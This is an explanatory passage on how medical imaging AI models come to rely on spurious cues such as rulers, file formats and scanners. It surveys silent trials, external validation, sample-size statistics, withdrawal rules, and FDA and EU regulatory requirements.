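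The outside datasets were usually smaller than the internal ones, so chance explains some of the drops. But if chance were the only cause, only about half of the algorithms would have done worse. Yu and colleagues also warn of publication bias. If developers tend not to publish poor outside results, the true share of large drops is higher.

The review counts results of outside tests rather than failures in daily use, and it does not establish that shortcuts caused the drops. A harder set of images also lowers a score, as CheXpert seems to have done for models from Boston. The review found no study characteristic associated with the size of the drop, so developers cannot use it to predict which models will lose accuracy.

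Accuracy can also decline over time at the same site. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found a decline in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs from several fields. It cautions that this figure does not estimate how many pathology tools will get worse.

### Tuberculosis software and former miners

The World Health Organization endorses software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in place of human readers, although it rates the certainty of the evidence as low. Former gold miners in southern Africa are difficult to screen with this software because many have silicosis, a scarring of the lungs from silica dust that can look like tuberculosis on an X-ray or hide it. Developers trained the existing products on populations where silicosis is rare or absent.

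*The Case for Local AI Development* (Terespolsky, Yassi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes how software for reading chest X-rays performed on images of miners. The AUROC for telling diseased lungs from normal ones was above 90%, and the best system exceeded 98%. For picking out tuberculosis from a mix that included silicosis and combined disease, the best system reached only 81%.

A change in the mix of patients can cause such a drop even if the software is unchanged. Suppose a system ranks tuberculosis above a normal lung 98% of the time but cannot tell tuberculosis from silicosis. If half of the people without tuberculosis have silicosis, its AUROC is the average of 98% and 50%, or 74%. The system has in effect learned to detect abnormal lungs, which works as long as most abnormal lungs in the data have tuberculosis. Removing information about abnormality would not fix this, because tuberculosis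 is itself an abnormality. The model needs training images of silicosis, which are rare in international collections.

The software also wrongly flagged many people without tuberculosis in the general South African population, where silicosis is uncommon. This happened in an evaluation of 12 products when they were set to find as many cases as the World Health Organization requires. Several products did significantly worse on people over 55 and on people who had previously had tuberculosis.

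Terespolsky and colleagues also examined how a public model represents about 2,000 X-rays from miners who had claimed compensation. The miners' images formed one cluster, apart from the international images, and within it the images with and without tuberculosis lay close together. The labels may partly explain this, because most of the miners' tuberculosis was inactive, so "positive" may have meant something different in the two collections.

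In a separate experiment on international X-rays, the most accurate of three models (95%) appeared to rely on a letter "J" in the corner of the image. A model with 80% accuracy focused on the nodule. The published heatmaps cover one example per model, which is too few to establish how often either model relied on these features. All these results come from collected images, so they do not measure how the software affected miners' care.

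### A fault traced to image size

The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, uses 17 imaging tools that its own staff developed. One of them outlines arteries in the neck and at the base of the brain on CT scans. During 2024 it failed more and more often. When it failed, specialists had to draw the outlines from scratch, which raised the median turnaround time from 19 to 44 minutes.

In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for processing CT images whose individual error reports showed no pattern. At the tool's annual review, they traced many of the failures to a new type of scanner that often produced larger images and thinner slices. The tool could process some of the scanner's images, but failed because of these differences in size and thickness. The team stopped sending it images larger than 512 by 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 millimeters,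 and developed a new model to handle them.

This failure was easy to notice because the tool produced no output. A model that follows a shortcut still produces an answer, which may look normal.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a model runs on current patients, but their clinicians do not see its output. Researchers can measure its accuracy without putting patients at risk, and the output cannot influence the treatment decisions later used to judge it.

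In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model for infants with hydronephrosis, kidney swelling that occurs when urine drains poorly. The model uses ultrasound images to predict which children will need surgery for an obstruction. Its AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data, but 0.50, no better than guessing, on 523 new kidney examinations at the same Toronto hospital in 2020. It flagged every kidney in the new examinations as obstructed.

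The researchers suspected that changes in the patients' ages, in which kidney was affected, or in image processing were to blame. They tried several corrections on the same trial data:

| Correction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Age and side of the kidney as extra inputs | 0.51 |
| Age set to zero for every patient | 0.57 |
| Side set to zero for every patient | 0.54 |
| New images saved in the original file format, with age and side | 0.85 |
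| New images saved in the original file format, images only | 0.84 |

The original images were JPEG files, a format that alters fine detail, while the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs restored most of the lost performance. This changed the images but not the model, so it is not a method for removing spurious correlations. The model may still depend on the file format and could fail again if the format changes.

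The model also still raised too many false alarms after the correction. The researchers had set its threshold to find 90% of obstructed kidneys. The corrected image-only version found 99% of them but correctly ruled out obstruction in only 26% of the unobstructed kidneys.

A model can also need a new threshold even when it ranks patients as well as before. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system silently at 12 London sites in 2023, using a threshold they had set on data from 2016. In about the first two weeks, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The system's AUROC was 0.98, the same as on the older data. After the researchers adjusted the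 threshold, its recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

Newer equipment may have contributed to the change. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference in stored Swiss mammograms, where a commercial tool with a single threshold flagged 23.5% of images from a Siemens device and 5.0% from a Philips device. Adjusting a threshold can correct the number of recalls, but the scores still depend on the equipment.

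*From prediction to practice* describes a silent test of a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. Its AUROC was 0.65 in validation and 0.61 on 5,882 appointments in the silent test. The most predictive input was the recorded reason for the appointment. The share of appointments with the reason "None Given" fell from 13–15% in the early training years to 5–6% later. A missing reason may reflect how staff kept records rather than anything about the patient, so the model may have relied on a spurious correlation that later weakened. But the mix of body parts scanned also changed, and the paper attributes only part of the decline in AUROC to such shifts.

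### Removal methods in live use

None of these trials compared a removal method with ordinary training. A search of the medical research database PubMed for silent trials and monitored deployments found no such comparison either. The search did not cover randomized trials, before-and-after studies or fields outside medicine, so one may exist.

The closest example is a study by Kwong and colleagues, who retrained their model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidney examinations. The AUROC was 0.91 with age and kidney side as inputs and 0.92 without them, so correcting for these two suspected causes brought no benefit once the file format was right. However, giving a model a patient's age is meant to adjust for a change in the mix of patients, not to stop the model from relying on age.

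Most research on reducing bias in medical AI ends well before live use. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies that presented a method for this purpose. Four tested the method on independent outside data, one did so partially, using the test set of a public competition, and the other 11 did not. The reviewers considered none of the methods fully validated in prospective clinical use.

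Some of the 16 studies also lack a suitable baseline. One study balanced the numbers of men and women in data on knee osteoarthritis but did not train a model on the unbalanced data, so the effect of balancing is unknown. A more informative study combined stain normalization with varied stain colors in training, which raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.84 in tests across medical centers, but it used stored slides.

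The review by Tseng and colleagues is a rough guide to how often researchers test removal methods outside their own data, because several of the studies it covers dealt with rare diagnoses rather than shortcuts. Tseng and colleagues also ran their search in October 2024, almost two years before publication, and excluded studies that used MIMIC data mainly for technical benchmarking. They may therefore have missed relevant tests on outside data.

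### Why live data rarely isolate the cause

Routine records often do not show which patients a cue is misleading for, and few hospitals would think of a file format as a cue until it caused a model to fail. Even when the records are complete, the important groups can be tiny. In the second Toronto trial, the model found every obstructed kidney among girls, but there were only six such examinations. A model that misses 39% of these cases would still have about a 5% chance of finding all six.

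Outcomes can also take years to appear. Doctors usually monitor infants with hydronephrosis by ultrasound every three to six months for several years. In breast screening, some cancers appear only between screenings or at the next one, three years later. In the older British data, Google's system detected 91.3% of the cancers found at the original screening, but only 54.1% of all cancers found within 39 months. An evaluation based on the first few months would therefore overstate the share of cancers the system detects. It would also favor models that agree with the human readers, because it would count only cancers those readers helped find.

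*Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, acknowledges that hospitals cannot calculate such error rates in real time. It suggests comparing the model's output with the radiologist's final report instead. But if the radiologist saw the output before writing the report, the two may agree because the model influenced the radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that if software reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, hospitals can no longer audit disagreements between the software and radiologists.

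When a system in use is updated, other things usually change at the same time. Between the two Toronto trials, the AUROC of the image-only version rose from 0.84 to 0.92. The researchers had added the first trial's data to the training set, but the patients also differed: obstruction was present in 26% of examinations in the first trial and 11% in the second. Either change could have affected the AUROC. A before-and-after study of a removal method would have the same problem. If a hospital installs a debiased model and a new scanner in the same month and the miss rate then falls from 20% to 15%, the scanner alone might account for the improvement.

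Comparing two versions on the same patients avoids this problem. Kelly and colleagues compared their thresholds this way, calculating how many of the later women the system would have recalled under the original setting. A hospital could also run an ordinary and a debiased model silently on the same patients, so that a new scanner or a different mix of patients would affect the data for both. The hospital would still have to wait for the outcomes and would need enough patients for whom the cue is misleading.

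## What evidence a developer needs before relying on a method

A silent comparison of an ordinary and a debiased model takes months and many confirmed diagnoses. Checks that need less time and data should come first, because a method that fails one of them does not merit a trial. The table lists seven steps, roughly in order of effort, and the claim that a good result at each step supports.

| Step | Claim it supports |
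|---|---|
| 1. Change the cue in the input and see whether the ordinary model's answers change | The model relies on the cue |
| 2. Compare the method with ordinary training and resampling, with equal tuning | The gain comes from the method |
| 3. Choose settings only with data that will really be available | The developer can obtain the gain in practice |
| 4. Vary the strength of the link between cue and label | The method helps over a known range of conditions |
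| 5. Test at outside sites where the link differs | The advantage transfers to those sites |
| 6. Run both models silently on current patients | The advantage holds with today's patients and equipment |
| 7. Monitor each group, with a written rule for withdrawal | The model remains fit for use |

Suppose a model is trained to detect melanoma in photographs of moles. In its training data, doctors had placed a ruler beside 90% of the malignant moles and 20% of the benign ones. The developer is considering a method meant to stop the model from relying on rulers.

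### Tests on the developer's own data

For step 1, the developer can paste a ruler into photographs that lack one and count how many answers change. The developer also needs a control edit, because covering skin with anything might change the answer. Suppose the model flags 10% of a set of benign photographs, 25% after the developer adds a ruler, and 12% after the developer adds a blank strip of the same size. The ruler then accounts for about 13 percentage points. If the answers hardly change, the developer can stop, since there is little to remove and removal may lower accuracy. Showing that the representation contains information about rulers is not enough, because a model can encode a cue without using it.

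A developer can't easily paste some cues, such as a patient's age, into an image. For these cues, the developer can compare error rates between groups of patients who have the same diagnosis but differ in the cue. This is weaker evidence, because the disease may be harder to see in one group.

In step 2, the developer tunes ordinary training, resampling and the new method equally. With the 12 settings and three seeds that Yang and colleagues used for chest X-rays, this means training 108 models. All three procedures must receive any extra labelled data. If the new method refits its last layer on 500 photographs with ruler labels, the ordinary model should also train on those 500. Resampling should be included because it came close to the best specialised methods in several planted-cue experiments, and using it everywhere worked about as well as choosing a method by its results on the closest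 benchmark.

Before training, the developer should write down which data will be used to choose between the models (step 3). A published gain that depended on a large, balanced validation set is weak evidence for a developer who has only eight images of melanomas without a ruler. The developer must not use the final test data to make this choice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that manufacturers keep test data away from the people who develop the model. If a developer sees the outside test results, changes a setting and tests again, the outside test becomes part of model selection.

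For step 4, the developer can build training sets in which the ruler agrees with the diagnosis in 50%, 70%, 85%, 95% and 98% of photographs, and train all three procedures on each. The 50% set has no link to remove, so it shows how much the method harms performance when it is unnecessary. In the example, with equal numbers of malignant and benign moles, the ruler agrees with the diagnosis in 85% of photographs. Müller and Berens found that some methods already helped on X-rays with a link of that strength, but none helped much on handwritten digits, so the developer cannot assume a benefit.

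The developer should also repeat step 1 on the debiased model with other cues, such as ink marks and dark corners, in case the method has made the model rely on them more.

### Outside sites and current patients

In step 5, the choice of sites matters as much as their number. At a clinic where doctors photograph every mole with a ruler, the ruler doesn't help distinguish malignant moles from benign ones, and a model that relies on it will flag many benign moles as malignant. At a clinic that uses rulers the same way as the training clinic, relying on them will make the model more accurate, so an outside test there can miss the shortcut. For each site, the developer should report how often rulers appear beside malignant and benign moles, and how accurate both models are in each of the four groups.

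Testing on more patients does not make up for testing at too few sites. Suppose a developer picks three sites at random from all those where the model might be used, and the debiased model beats the ordinary one at all three. The method could still help at as few as 37% of sites, because at that rate three random sites would all show a benefit about 5% of the time (0.37³). To show with 95% confidence that the method helps at 90% of sites or more, the developer would need to test it at 29 random sites without a failure. Few developers can test at that many sites, so part of the testing falls to the buyers. Haoran Zhang, a lead author of the X-ray study, advises hospitals to evaluate any outside model thoroughly on their own data and to train their own when they have enough (quoted in Trafton, *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*).

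Few methods have reached step 6. Tseng and colleagues reviewed 16 methods and rated the evidence for 11 as preliminary and for the other five as clinical validation. They gave none the highest grade, which is for evidence from clinical use.

A silent trial measures the model's accuracy, not whether patients receive better care. Doctors who see the model's output may overrule a correct answer or accept a wrong one. The FDA therefore distinguishes tests of the software alone from reader studies, which compare doctors' performance with and without it.

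A driving policy can also run silently, computing its actions while a person drives. This is only an open-loop test, so the developer also needs closed-loop tests in a simulator and then supervised driving. For a reward model, the equivalent is to train a new language model against it and have people judge that model's answers.

### How many cases a claim needs

If a model has accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent cases from a group, the 95% interval for its true accuracy is approximately

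$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 85% measured on 50 cases has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. That range is too wide for a developer to tell whether the method is useful.

When a model makes no errors at all in $n$ cases, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is misleading. A better approach is to ask which failure rate $f$ would produce a perfect score only 5% of the time:

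$$(1-f)^n = 0.05, \qquad f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

No failures in 300 cases from a patient group puts the failure rate for that group below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If the group makes up 5% of patients, a developer needs about 6,000 patients to find 300 of its members.

Often only some members of a group are relevant to a particular kind of error. Suppose 5% of all photographs show a melanoma, and 10% of those melanomas have no ruler beside them. The group that matters for missed cancers, melanomas without a ruler, is then 0.5% of all photographs.

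| Cases in the group | Margin at 85% accuracy | Highest plausible failure rate after no failures | Patients needed if the group is 5% | Patients needed if it is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±9.9 points | 5.8% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300 | ±4.0 points | 1.0% | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 points | 0.3% | 20,000 | 200,000 |

Even very large collections can contain too few cases of a condition in one patient group. Yang and colleagues compared patient groups using images from Boston, 8,279 of which were of Black patients. If a collapsed lung was as common in those images as in the whole collection (3.4%), about 280 of them showed one.

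The studies that Tseng and colleagues reviewed vary widely in sample size. One study on checking radiotherapy plans had only 12 faulty plans, so a model that caught all 12 could still miss up to 22% of such plans. Another study adjusted risk scores separately for each patient group and required at least 5,000 people per group.

The formulas also assume independent cases, and photographs of the same patient are not independent. One collection in the review has 88,692 eye images from 44,346 people, two per person. If a model is always right or wrong about both eyes together, 300 images from 150 people count as only 150 independent cases, and a perfect score puts an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate instead of 1%.

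Comparing two models takes fewer patients if both are tested on the same ones. Suppose the removal method raises accuracy in a group from 80% to 85%. With separate patients for each model, a trial needs about 900 per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With shared patients, the difference in accuracy depends only on cases where one model is right and the other is wrong. If the debiased model alone is right in 8% of cases and the ordinary model alone in 3%, about 340 patients in total are enough.

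Checking many groups creates false alarms. If a method makes no difference in any of 20 groups, a developer who runs an independent test on each at the 5% level still has a 64% chance of at least one significant result. The developer should therefore name the most important groups in advance and apply a stricter threshold to the rest.

### A rule for withdrawal

A monitoring plan for step 7 needs a threshold for action, which the developer should choose before seeing any monitoring results. Suppose the model missed 10% of melanomas photographed without a ruler in the silent trial, and the clinics that use it see 20 such melanomas a month. The developer might decide to withdraw the model if it misses six or more of the 20. If the miss rate stays at 10%, this rule will trigger in about 1% of months, which gives a 13% chance of a needless withdrawal in a year. If the miss rate rises to 30%,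 the rule has a 58% chance of triggering in any one month and a 93% chance of triggering within three months.

If the group makes up 0.5% of photographs, collecting 20 cases a month takes 4,000 photographs a month. A single clinic will rarely have that many, so clinics that use the same model should pool their counts. They must also look for cases the model missed, because patients whose photographs are not flagged may never have a biopsy. Dermatologists can do this by reading a random sample of the unflagged photographs. The plan should also specify who can withdraw the model and what replaces it, for example a dermatologist who reads every photograph.

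Because diagnoses arrive late, the developer also needs triggers based on the inputs. A new camera, a different file format or a sudden change in the share of photographs with rulers should pause the model until somebody has checked it. The FDA suggests that monitoring plans cover shifts in input data, disease prevalence and users' behaviour, and set out corrective action, but it does not suggest a threshold for withdrawal.

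Retraining after a withdrawal produces a new model, and the old evidence only partly applies to it. A separate FDA guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (current version August 2025), describes how manufacturers can get planned changes authorized in advance. A developer who expects to add images from new cameras could include that change in such a plan, along with the tests the retrained model must pass.

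### When group labels are missing

A developer without group labels should label the test data first, because nobody can measure whether a method worked without those labels. This can be quick. To study missed cancers, the developer in the example needs ruler labels only for the melanomas. If 10% of melanomas lack a ruler, 3,000 melanoma photographs will include about 300 without one, and a person spending five seconds on each photograph can label all 3,000 in a little over four hours.

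Some labels already exist. Medical images usually come with the hospital, scanner model, file format and date, although someone may have to extract these before an export deletes them. A developer can search for words to label data for a text filter, and can use the recorded actions in driving data to find frames where the action changes.

Training a classifier to find the cue is riskier, because its mistakes can make the model being tested look more accurate on a rare group than it is. Suppose the model is right in 60% of cases in the rare group and 95% elsewhere. If only half of the examples that the classifier assigns to the rare group belong there, the measured accuracy for that group will be about 78%, which hides half of the 35-point gap. A person should therefore check the examples assigned to the group, and also a random sample of the rest, since the classifier may find only the obvious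 members.

Labels such as race or health status also raise legal questions. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the European Union's AI Act in July 2026, extends the legal basis for processing personal data for certain kinds of bias detection, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The FDA accepts that demographic data may be missing, but it then asks the manufacturer to explain why, justify the evaluation without them, and describe how it has controlled the resulting risk.

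If labelling is impossible, a developer can still test whether the model uses a suspected cue by editing inputs, because the developer knows what each edit changed. Worst-class accuracy is a reasonable rule for choosing settings in this case, though it can fail when the shortcut raises accuracy in every class. To find a cue that nobody suspects, the best option is to have people examine a random sample of the model's confident errors. None of these methods supports a claim about accuracy in a particular group.

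### What regulators and standards ask for

In its draft, the FDA warns of spurious correlations, such as a ruler in photographs of melanoma or diseased patients who were all imaged on the same instrument. It says these correlations are particularly hard to find when the test data contain them too. It recommends test data from sites that had no part in development, and says that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also asks for separate results by age, sex, race, ethnicity, site, equipment and other relevant confounding factors, which could include the presence of a ruler.

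These recommendations cover much of step 5 and parts of steps 3, 6 and 7. But a manufacturer needs enough patients for a statistically reliable result in a group only if it makes a specific claim about that group. For most devices that reach the market by showing equivalence to an existing one, the FDA does not generally require a monitoring plan. And its recommendations on data, model development and validation do not include a comparison between a debiased and an ordinary model. This is reasonable for an agency that judges whether a device is safe and effective, but it means that a device's authorization is not evidence that its removal method works. (The FDA uses "validation" for this final evaluation, not for choosing settings.)

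The draft is not binding, and the final version would not be either. The FDA put it only on its second-tier list of priorities for fiscal 2026, but in October 2026 made finalizing it a top priority for the following 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). In January 2026, the agency withdrew an older guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026). It also widened the range of decision-support software that it does not treat as a medical device, but that range still excludes software that analyzes medical images.

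The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The National Law Review reports that the Digital Omnibus delayed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in education or credit assessment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Article 10, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires high-quality data for training, validation and testing. Developers must check these data for possible biases and ensure that they are sufficiently representative for the system's purpose and reflect the setting where it will be used. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and addresses feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. As adopted in 2024, neither article names shortcuts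 or spurious correlations. A developer could use the evidence from steps 1 to 5 to meet both articles, but could also argue that the data are representative without testing for a shortcut.

The Act leaves cars largely to separate vehicle law, and developers of automated driving rely more on technical standards. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It gives developers considerable freedom in choosing the evidence. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles and also calls for a safety argument, including one about the data.

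AMLAS, a method from the University of York, sets out how to build such an argument for a machine-learning component. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Verification uses data that the development team has not seen.

A safety case suits evidence about shortcuts because it ties each result to a specific claim. In the melanoma example, the top claim might be that the model finds at least 80% of melanomas photographed without a ruler at a specified type of clinic. Group counts support the part of the argument about data, and the outside test supports the part about verification. A high score on Waterbirds would support neither. But a safety case addresses only the hazards someone has listed. If nobody lists reliance on rulers, the argument can look complete even if the developer has done none of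 the seven steps.

### The cost of testing rare groups

A developer may object that these demands cannot be met for the groups they are meant to protect. Collecting 60,000 photographs to find 300 relevant melanomas could cost more than developing the model. A small company might abandon the model or exclude the group, and patients would then wait longer for a tool that could be better than current care. Regulators' rules reflect this concern. The FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers" in groups about which the manufacturer makes no claim, and the Digital Omnibus simplifies documentation for smaller companies (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

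A developer can avoid much of the effort by searching for cases instead of waiting for them. Estimating the miss rate among melanomas photographed without a ruler requires 300 such melanomas but no benign moles, and the developer can look for these melanomas in the archives of several hospitals. Estimating the false-alarm rate requires only a separate sample of benign moles, which are plentiful. But archived cases may be easier or more severe than new ones, so the silent trial is still necessary.

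Steps 1 to 4 need no new patients, only some computing time and a few days of labelling, and they will eliminate methods that do not beat resampling. Pooling data across hospitals also helps after release. Twenty hospitals that each see 15 relevant patients a year will together have 300 after one year, which is enough for a useful bound.

The developer can also limit the intended use to the conditions the evidence covers. If the method was tested only on photographs with a ruler, the developer can instruct users to include one in every photograph, which also removes the link between ruler and diagnosis. A patient's age or race can't be standardized this way. Excluding a group from the intended use protects its members from an untested model but also denies them any benefit. The developer could instead limit the model to a second reader for that group, so that it can add suspected cases but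 not overrule a doctor who suspects disease.

Some groups are too small to test precisely. If only 12 cases exist anywhere, no analysis can reliably distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails a fifth of the time. Requiring a margin of two percentage points for such a group would block every model, including good ones. But with so few cases, the developer also has no basis for claiming that a removal method protects the group. The developer should report the number of cases and the full confidence interval, and choose a simple method with few settings.
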